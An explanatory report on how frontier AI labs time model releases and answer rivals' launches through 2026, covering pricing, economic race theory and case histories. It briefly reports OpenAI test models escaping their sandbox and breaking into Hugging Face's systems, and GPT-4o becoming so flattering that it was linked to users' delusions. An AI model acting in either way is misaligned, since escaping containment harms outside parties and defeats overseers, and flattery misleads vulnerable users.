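# How frontier AI labs race to release first, and how surprise launches shape expectations

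## The companies, their releases and what it means to be first

Frontier labs are the companies whose best artificial intelligence models are among the most capable in existence. A model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, code, images and other data so that it can answer questions, write software or work through long tasks on a computer. There are fewer than a dozen frontier labs, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and they often release new models within days of one another. Between 9 and 17 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship, the lab's strongest general model. Alibaba, a Chinese company, launched one on the 16th, according to TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in thirteen months, and 9to5Mac lists six numbered versions in between, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6.

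The lead changes about as fast. In spring 2026, several corporate technology chiefs told Axios for *AI's endless game of thrones* that their departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch suppliers.

### The labs and their businesses

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the Claude models. Neither has an older business to fall back on, so a disappointing model hurts its only source of income. Early in 2026 OpenAI missed its internal targets for revenue and users, while Anthropic, whose coding tool had gone viral, reached its year-end goal of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early. Both also want to go public. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a confidential filing on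 1 June 2026, that OpenAI followed a week later, and that executives at each firm pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans. Altman later suggested that OpenAI might delay its listing to focus on safety, and both companies were still private in October, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

Google can withstand a rival releasing first because its parent company, Alphabet, earns its money chiefly from advertising, and Google can put its models into products with enormous audiences. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the fast everyday model in its current family, is already the default in the AI Mode of Google Search.

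Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is in a similar position but returned to the frontier only this year. Until 2026 it was best known for its Llama models, which were open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. It then spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems and in April released Muse Spark, which went straight into the Meta AI app (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes that it was also the first model Meta kept closed. The latest, Muse Wonder, is closed as well, and Meta charges up to $200 a month for the full version. In Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says rivals concentrate on automating office work while Meta builds for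 people's personal lives.

Microsoft takes part in the race largely by selling other companies' models. Its cloud service sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Microsoft earns money whichever of the two is ahead. Google does a little of this too, since Google Cloud sells Claude alongside Gemini.

The rocket company SpaceX bought Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, listed its own shares on the Nasdaq in June and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Most people still call it xAI. The group also bought the coding tool Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5, the group's first model after the listing, as a tool for coding and office tasks more than a chatbot for the public.

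Chinese labs, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, often release open weights. Once other people have the weights, the lab cannot withdraw the model or control what others charge to run it. However, Alibaba has not released the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it sells only as an online service.

### From training to use

A model passes through several stages before customers can use it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI wrote about it at almost every stage.

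Astra began as an internal model, one that a lab uses itself but has not released. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's rulebook for deciding what safeguards a model needs. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and promised to bring in government agencies and safety organisations as testers.

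OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra to its staff "weeks before launch", according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document, describes an alignment test that Astra models had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before more employees got them as coding agents. Outside testers included Gray Swan, a security firm that checked how well the model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

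Next came the announcement, a lab's public statement that a model exists, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Astra arguably had three. The first was the August disclosure. The second was OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, which confirmed the Critical rating, admitted that the company had delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards, and promised the model "soon". The third was the formal launch on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a limited set of organisations in a programme named Daybreak Access could use the model that day, while paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get it "in the coming days". Access for selected partners or verified organisations only is called limited access.

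By the next week, Astra was in general release, meaning any customer could use it. About five weeks had passed since OpenAI first told the public about the model's hacking ability. The price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On 17 November OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and charged $8 and $40, a cut of 20%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic had made the same cut, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, eight days earlier. Cuts are common, but some prices rise. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory price of $2 and $10, which it set to double on 1 December.

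Anthropic stages its releases differently and can keep limited access as a permanent tier. It released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in early April 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic then launched two versions of the preview's successor together, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has tighter limits on what users can do. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 follow the same arrangement. Even a general release can be interrupted, as when Fable 5 became unavailable for a while after its launch before Anthropic restored it.

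### Four ways of being first

"First" can mean that a lab was the first to have a capability, announce it, or let customers use it, or that it placed first in a ranking. People often switch between these meanings, and labs have an incentive to use whichever makes them look best.

AutomationBench tests models on business workflows. In the results that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, and the best of the older models scores 42.5%. If the capability in question is passing 50%, only Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 have it among the models compared.

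- Google was first to make its model known, through a preview for cyber defenders in late October.
- Anthropic was first to let ordinary customers use such a model, on 9 November. Google's general release of Carbon came one day later.
- On the ranking itself, Google is first.

Only the two companies' internal test logs could show which of them had the capability first. This is usually the case, and it is a problem because a capability can matter well before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models still in testing escaped from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The oldest example of the difference between having a capability first and releasing it first is ChatGPT, which OpenAI rushed out in late 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on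 a chatbot.

Which model ranks first depends on the benchmark, and even on the model's settings. When Meta launched Muse Wonder in October, the full version beat every rival on a test of legal work, scoring 13.1 to GPT-6 Astra's 8.6. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 to Muse Wonder Full's 56, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. By late November, Fable 5.2 led that index, but only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it tied with its closest rivals at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

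Two other measures come up often. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Arena, a website formerly named LMArena and Chatbot Arena, shows users answers from two models without identifying the models, and turns the users' votes into a rating called the Arena score.

### Surprise, prediction markets and hazard rates

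Surprise is the difference between what people expected before an announcement and what it showed. If forecasters expected a score of 60 and the new model gets 66, the surprise is 6 points. Release dates can surprise people in the same way. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4*, a forecast from the second half of 2026, gave 15 June 2027 as its middle estimate for general release, with only a 10% chance of a date before 15 March. Google calls Carbon its most capable reasoning model, and if Carbon counts as the flagship, it arrived seven months ahead of the middle estimate.

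In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a lab releases a model by the end of the month implies about a 30% chance of release. Fees and low trading volume can push the price away from what traders believe.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given week, if it has not happened already. With a steady hazard of 10% a week, the chance of a release within four weeks is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. This is less than four times 10% because each week's 10% applies only if the release has not already come.

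### Flagship models in early December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their flagship models (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*; Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model and Sol as the one for everyday work. Google's line-up is less clear. In its developer changelog, Google described Gemini 4 Argon as its "most capable model" for complex tasks on 13 October, then gave Carbon that role four weeks later.

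xAI is the least settled. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) dates from 12 August, and Grok 4.7 has followed it. On 10 November Musk was planning a limited rollout of Grok 4.8 for later that week, while conceding that it was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

| Lab | Model | General release (2026) | Price in dollars per million tokens, input / output | Access |
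|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 8 / 40 | Anyone; the less restricted Mythos 5.2 only for verified organisations |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 8 / 40 | Developers, and paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 4 / 20 from 1 December | Developers; in the Gemini app, only the AI Ultra plan |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 3 / 15 | Developers and paying app users |
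| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 4 / 20 from 1 December | Developers |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 1.50 / 7.50 | Anyone, with a free tier |
| Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | Subscriptions up to $200 a month | Closed weights |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | After 12 August | — | Grok 4.8 still unreleased on 10 November |
| Microsoft | Sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | — | — | Through its cloud |
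| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 1.50 / 4.50 | Closed weights |

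## Why a lab launches a finished model now or holds it back

OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra for weeks before any customer did. Many models go through a similar period, when the model works and the lab knows roughly how good it is but still has to choose a release date. The lab weighs what the model could earn now against what waiting would save or improve, while guessing what rivals will do in the meantime.

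### What an early launch earns

The main gain from launching now is revenue, and the amount depends on whether customers stay once a rival catches up. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy gives several reasons they might. Conversation history does not move easily between providers. A company that uses a coding agent has to set up permissions and connections for it, and writes prompts and tests to suit one model's behavior.

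OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch models, gives a rough measure of this loyalty. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of its tokens, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had only 23% of the traffic, even though their usage had grown almost fortyfold since January 2025. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but customers leave when the price gap is wide enough. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

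Launching also gives a lab training data, because customers correct the model and show which answers satisfy them. Investors pay attention to launches too. Within days of launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Moonshot was reportedly pursuing a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual recurring revenue.

Labs care about being seen to lead, although the press coverage and easier hiring that come with it are harder to value in money. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named commercial pressure, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting as reasons new capabilities get out of the labs.

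### What waiting saves

Holding back a finished model gives a lab more time to test it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes to the model. That was in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI had fewer close rivals than it does now.

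Computing capacity is a harder limit. A lab serves customers, trains stronger models and does safety research on the same chips, so giving more to one use leaves less for the others. A popular launch can therefore slow development of the next model. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this tradeoff in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's illustrative numbers, a lab at full speed uses 50% of its computing for stronger models and 5% for safety, which leaves 45% for customers.

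Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with too little computing power set aside for customers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. At launch it produced about 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, demand exceeded capacity and Moonshot paused new subscriptions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after the announcement. From then on, anyone with enough chips could run the model.

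A lab that is short of chips can still launch a model to some users by charging more for it, or by offering it only on an expensive plan, as Google does with Gemini 4 Carbon in the Gemini app. It can also keep a large model inside the company and sell smaller models trained on the large one's outputs. One of the interviewed researchers expected labs to do this because the largest models are uneconomical to serve and because releasing them would let rivals copy them.

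This kind of copying is called distillation, in which a rival queries a model in bulk and trains on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas where Moonshot later reported Kimi K3's strongest results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on such data.

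Taboga doubts that distillation works as well as it sounds. An imitator learns what the stronger model does when a task goes well, but not how it recovers from mistakes. If the imitator has a 1% chance of straying at each step, it strays at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Labs can also launch a model while hiding its reasoning, which is the part most worth copying. Distillation is therefore a fairly weak reason to delay a launch, though a better one for keeping the very largest model private.

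Finally, a lab may want some people to have the model before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release with one that reaches defenders first and leaves attackers one model generation behind. In its calibrated game, the head start lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. The inputs are estimates from an "LLM-Delphi" panel, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The head start shrinks if attackers can get a good substitute elsewhere. DeepSeek gave many of them a substitute when it released its open-weight R1 in January 2025, so any single American lab could achieve less by withholding a model.

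### Pre-emption and leapfrogging in economic theory

Economists studied this kind of timing problem in the 1980s for patents and industrial technology. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Jennifer Reinganum models firms deciding when to adopt a cost-cutting technology. Waiting can make adoption cheaper, but a firm that adopts first takes profits from its rivals. In her model, firms that commit to their dates in advance adopt at different times.

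*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that cannot commit in advance to an adoption date. Suppose the best date to go first is 1 June. A rival who knows this would do better to go on 31 May, so the first firm moves to 30 May, and the date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. But when there is little to gain from going first, both firms can wait and adopt late together, which leaves them better off.

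The argument explains why AI labs might all launch earlier than any of them would like, but it fits AI only imperfectly. Fudenberg and Tirole's result that the firms end up with equal payoffs holds for two firms but not for larger groups, and there are close to a dozen frontier labs. In their model, the technology is also ready to sell the day it is discovered and does not improve afterwards, whereas a lab can keep training and testing.

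*Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) drops the assumption that a product's quality is fixed, and assumes instead that it rises steadily until a firm releases the product. In some markets the firms still rush. But if customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, one firm releases a weaker product early and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps developing, releases a better product and earns more overall. This is the best theoretical case for holding a model back, but it assumes that each firm launches only once. OpenAI can release GPT-5.5 and still sell GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, so it gives up much less by releasing early.

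Other models treat competition as a race. John Vickers, in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), starts from two runners who find running painful, especially at higher speeds. A runner who is far behind may decide that effort is futile, and the leader can then jog to the finish. Harris and Vickers, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), model this as a game in which two players take turns spending money to move forward, and both can see the whole track.

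Suppose two players are racing for a prize, and each thinks it is worth a single dash of at most 10 metres. One stands 8 metres from the line and the other 12. A 12-metre dash would take more effort than the prize is worth, and if the farther player makes a shorter move, the nearer one finishes. The farther player therefore gives up at once, and the nearer one behaves as if it had no rival. A player who values the prize more can make its rival give up even when the rival is closer to the line.

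Leapfrogging becomes possible when firms cannot see each other's progress. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which each firm can stop, walk one step or sprint two steps per period, and learns what its rival did only afterwards. Suppose the prize is worth 100, walking costs 8 and sprinting costs 20. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If the leader walks and the follower sprints, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize.

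In the solution to the equations with these numbers, the leader walks 40% of the time and sprints 60%, while the follower quits 76% of the time and sprints 24%. A follower two or more steps behind always quits. As the delay in seeing the rival's progress shrinks to zero, any lead is enough to make the follower quit.

This delay is the part of race theory that fits AI best, because labs cannot see one another's internal models. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the longer a new AI capability stays hidden before deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck to the race. It finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows, which reasonably describes November's releases.

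The prediction that followers drop out has mostly been wrong. Meta returned to the frontier this year after falling behind, and xAI keeps releasing models that Musk admits are not the best. A patent race ends when one competitor wins the only prize, but AI labs compete for first place again every few weeks and can still sell a model that ranks third.

Vickers also asks whether the leader or the laggard wants the next innovation more. In one example, two firms sell the same good, but the laggard has higher costs. The laggard has the greater incentive to innovate when 2*B* > 5*b* + 8*s*, where *B* is the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the leader's unit cost, *b* is the laggard's extra cost, and *s* is the saving from the innovation. If *B* is 100 and *b* is 10, the laggard is keener when the saving is 10, and the leader is keener when it is 20. Small, frequent improvements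 therefore favour a changing lead, although fiercer price competition has the opposite effect. AI labs compete on quality as well as cost, so this is an analogy at most.

### Holding a better model while in first place

None of these models quite covers a lab that already ranks first and has finished a better model. Suppose its public model scores 60 on some ranking and its unreleased one scores 66. On day 40, rivals will release a model that scores 63, and on day 100, one that scores 67.

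The lab leads for 100 days whether it launches the better model now or holds it and launches as soon as the rival model scoring 63 appears. In both cases, the lead lasts until somebody releases a model that scores above 66.

A lab in second place, by contrast, loses time in first place by waiting. If its public model scores 58, a rival's scores 60, and its finished but unreleased model scores 66, it takes first place only when it launches the unreleased model.

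| Situation | Days first if it launches now | Days first if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Leads with 60, can respond at once | 100 | 100 |
| Leads with 60, needs a week to respond | 100 | 93 |
| Leads with 60, but a rival goes straight to 67 on day 40 | 40 | 40, and the 66 never ranks first |
| Trails with 58, waits ten days | 100 | 90 |

Response time matters most in this comparison. GPT-6 Astra took about five weeks to go from first disclosure to general release, and a lab that started testing only after a rival overtook it could lose that much time. A lab that tests in advance can respond much faster. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out.

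Time in first place is also only part of what a launch is worth. Suppose the better model would earn an extra $5 million a day, the chips needed to serve it are worth $4 million a day to the lab's research, and a day in first place is worth $3 million in publicity. If the lab holds the model for 40 days and then takes a week to respond to a rival's launch, the model goes on sale 47 days late and the lab loses 7 days in first place. Holding then costs 47 × 5 + 7 × 3 = $256 million and saves 47 × 4 = $188 million, so the lab should launch at once. If the chips are worth $6 million a day to research, holding saves 47 × 6 = $282 million and the lab should wait. Revenue and computing capacity decide the matter in this example, because the $21 million in publicity is too small to change either result.

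Launching a new model tends to bring in less extra revenue for a leader than for a challenger, because many of the leader's buyers are already paying for its old model. That makes holding the new one back more attractive to the leader, which can also keep using it internally to speed up its own research.

However, holding a model back becomes a worse choice over time. If news of the model leaks, rivals learn what they have to beat before the lab has earned anything from it. A model's knowledge also stops at the end of its training, so a model held for six months is six months more out of date when it goes on sale. Meanwhile, a rival may surpass it, as in the third row of the table.

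### Do American labs keep models in reserve?

Some commentators think American labs hold back finished models and release them whenever a competitor gets close. Their best example is July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and new models from Anthropic and Google followed within days. Taboga considers the sequence consistent with labs keeping models in reserve but adds that "no public evidence confirms it".

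No lab can train a frontier model in a few days, so Claude Opus 5 must have been finished, or close to it, when Kimi K3 appeared. Opus 5 then topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so Anthropic had an unreleased model better than any it was selling. The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was saving it for an occasion like this or was about to launch it anyway.

There are two reasons to lean towards the ordinary explanation. First, Kimi K3 entered the index in third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic had not lost the lead and had no need to release a model it was holding back. Second, coincidence is more likely than it looks. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6, OpenAI released a new version about every eight weeks, which gives about a 12% chance of a release in any given week. If Anthropic and Google release at the same pace and all three time their launches without regard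 to their rivals, the chance that at least one of them launches in a given week is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%.

Better evidence would come from inside the labs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got some for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, all four companies confirmed that these were their best models at the time, and METR found none significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May.

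METR's comparison is evidence against a large reserve of unreleased models, but its dates leave room for a small one. METR compared models from February and March with what the public knew in mid-May, nine to thirteen weeks later, so an internal lead of two or three months would not show up. "Publicly documented" is also a looser standard than "released". Claude Mythos Preview probably meets it, although ordinary customers could not use it.

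METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw from the exercise without the public finding out, and that companies could redact information about themselves. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so the report does little to show which one has the largest gap. xAI and the Chinese labs did not take part.

OpenAI's record points to a similar gap, with six months for GPT-4 and at least five weeks for GPT-6 Astra. This evidence fits a gap of some weeks to a few months for models that labs go on to sell. That is long enough for a lab to have a model ready when a rival launches, but too short to suggest that labs are stockpiling models.

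It is harder to say whether a lab is holding back a model it never intends to sell. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models, which the public cannot use, from internally deployed models, which do privileged work inside the lab whether or not the public can also use them.

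Outsiders would find the abilities of models held in reserve especially hard to assess. Customers notice and complain when a released model goes wrong, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that nothing comparable happens with a model kept inside the company. METR tentatively plans to repeat its exercise in late 2026. Comparing internal and public models on the same day would directly measure the gap between them.

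## How labs answer each other's launches

A response launch is a release whose date a lab chose or changed because of a rival's release. Labs rarely admit to one, though staff sometimes tell reporters that a lab changed its plans. There have been a few good examples of changed plans since 2022, and many more cases where people assume a connection because two labs launched close together.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

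OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in response to news of Anthropic's chatbot, which nobody could use yet. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman gave the order to fast-track ChatGPT two weeks before its release on 30 November 2022. Anthropic did not offer Claude to customers until 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day. OpenAI's rush is close to what Fudenberg and Tirole's model of pre-emption predicts.

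Google reacted to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red", an internal alarm that moves staff from other work to one urgent problem. In *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, and had held it back because it still had too many problems. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT, and opened it to the public in the US and Britain on 21 March. Bard's promotional material included a wrong answer about a space telescope, which suggests haste.

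On 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on a model from OpenAI, in which it had invested. Journalists had been reporting Microsoft's plans for a month, so Google had time to announce first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

### GPT-4o and Google I/O

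Google announces the date of I/O, its annual developer conference, well in advance, so a rival can plan around it. The 2024 keynote was on 14 May. On 10 May OpenAI said it would hold a livestream, which 9to5Google (2024) noted would start exactly 24 hours before Google's keynote. OpenAI used it to launch GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and identify objects through a camera. Free users also got features that had required a subscription, including web search and a memory for personal details, according to Fortune (2024).

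Google responded to OpenAI's launch just before the livestream began, posting a clip in which someone points a phone at the I/O stage and Google's Gemini assistant describes the scene (Business Insider).

Android Authority (2024) reported that OpenAI had been expected to launch a search engine on 9 May and now planned to do so on the 13th, to upstage Google. Altman replied that the event was "not GPT-5, not a search engine", according to TechRadar's *How to watch today’s big OpenAI launch* (2024), and OpenAI launched no search engine that day. Because the report was wrong about the product, it is weak evidence that OpenAI moved its date.

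The better evidence is that OpenAI gave three days' notice of an event scheduled for the day before a keynote that the industry already knew about. It had done something similar in February, when it previewed its video model, Sora, on the day Google announced Gemini 1.5.

### American labs after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. By 27 January its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) is typical of the press coverage.

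OpenAI had scheduled o3-mini before R1 came out. It previewed the model in December, when Altman said it would arrive around the end of January, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and would release it in about two weeks, as BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* noted at the time. OpenAI shipped it exactly two weeks later. Someone who looked only at the two launch dates would wrongly conclude that o3-mini was launched in response to R1.

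With o3-mini, OpenAI gave free users access to one of its reasoning models for the first time, and it tripled subscribers' daily limit from 50 messages to 150. Around the same time, Microsoft made OpenAI's larger o1 model free to everyone using its Copilot assistant (MyInd's *OpenAI launches o3-mini model, expands free ChatGPT access amid DeepSeek disruption* (2025)). OpenAI may have planned free access all along, but DeepSeek's free app had just reached the top of the app store when both companies made these changes.

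Altman wrote on 28 January that OpenAI would "pull up some releases," but he didn't name them. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* (2025) reproduces the post. One of the releases may have been deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources. This is a guess based on its launch on 2 February, a Sunday, which is an odd day for a launch.

### OpenAI's "code red"

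The best-documented response was to Google's launch of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Google put the model into Search the same day, and it took first place on LMArena (now Arena).

OpenAI had reason to worry before that. Monthly users of the Gemini app had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The article also cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the corporate market had dropped to 27%, against 40% for Anthropic. OpenAI disputes the estimate and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

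On Monday 1 December, thirteen days after Gemini 3 launched, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, later said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone to focus on one goal. Kahn and colleagues name DeepSeek and Claude as causes of earlier ones. This code red was to last eight weeks, longer than usual because of the holidays.

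Altman paused or delayed several projects:

- advertising, including ads that OpenAI was testing for shopping queries
- AI agents for shopping and health tasks
- Pulse, a feature that writes users a personalised morning report
- the Sora video generator, for eight weeks

*OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* (Sun, 2025) reports the first three, and *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports the pause on Sora. The response was expensive because OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping for future revenue.

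The freed staff were to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and less prone to refusing harmless questions. Altman also wanted to top LMArena through "better use of user signals", meaning more training on the answers that users prefer. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily that way, which raised engagement but also helped make the model so flattering that families of some users blamed it for delusions and suicides. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints the Journal's longer account of this, including OpenAI's assurance that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

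#### The date of GPT-5.2

The Verge reported on 5 December that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in the month to the 9th. Its sources called the model OpenAI's first answer to Gemini 3, according to Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*. The Journal added that executives had overruled some employees who asked for more time to improve the model.

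OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 and 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come 97 days after GPT-5.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct response to a rival's launch. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), she says that the code red helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had spent many months on the model, and companies such as Notion and Shopify had been testing it for several weeks, so it existed before Altman's code red memo.

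Most of this is compatible with a moved date, because a company can work on a model for months and still bring its launch forward by a week or two, especially if testers already have the model. The disagreement is about why OpenAI picked that week. The Verge's sources were anonymous, but they said on 5 December that the launch would come early the next week, and they were off by only two days. The Journal's account of staff asking for more time also fits a moved date. Simo was presenting a product and had an obvious reason not to call it rushed. Altman told CNBC on launch day that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, so OpenAI had clearly been watching Gemini 3's effect. OpenAI probably moved the date because of Google.

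Press accounts also differ on what GPT-5.2 was. Sun describes a model code-named Garlic that still needed more training, testing and safety evaluations in early December. Kahn and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 was Garlic, and Altman teased the launch with a video of cooking with a lot of garlic. If both accounts are right, OpenAI did the remaining work in little more than a week. But Sun treats Garlic as a larger model separate from GPT-5.2. It is also hard to see how testers could have had an unfinished model for several weeks, so somebody probably confused two versions.

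OpenAI followed with a new image generator on 16 December to compete with Google's popular Nano Banana. It planned to release another model in January and then end the code red. Altman explained the urgency by comparing competitors to a pandemic that has to be fought early. Kahn and colleagues quote the rule that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen".

Some of the pauses became permanent. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that OpenAI later wound down Sora and other side projects after falling behind Anthropic, and that Simo has left the company.

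### The launches of 2026

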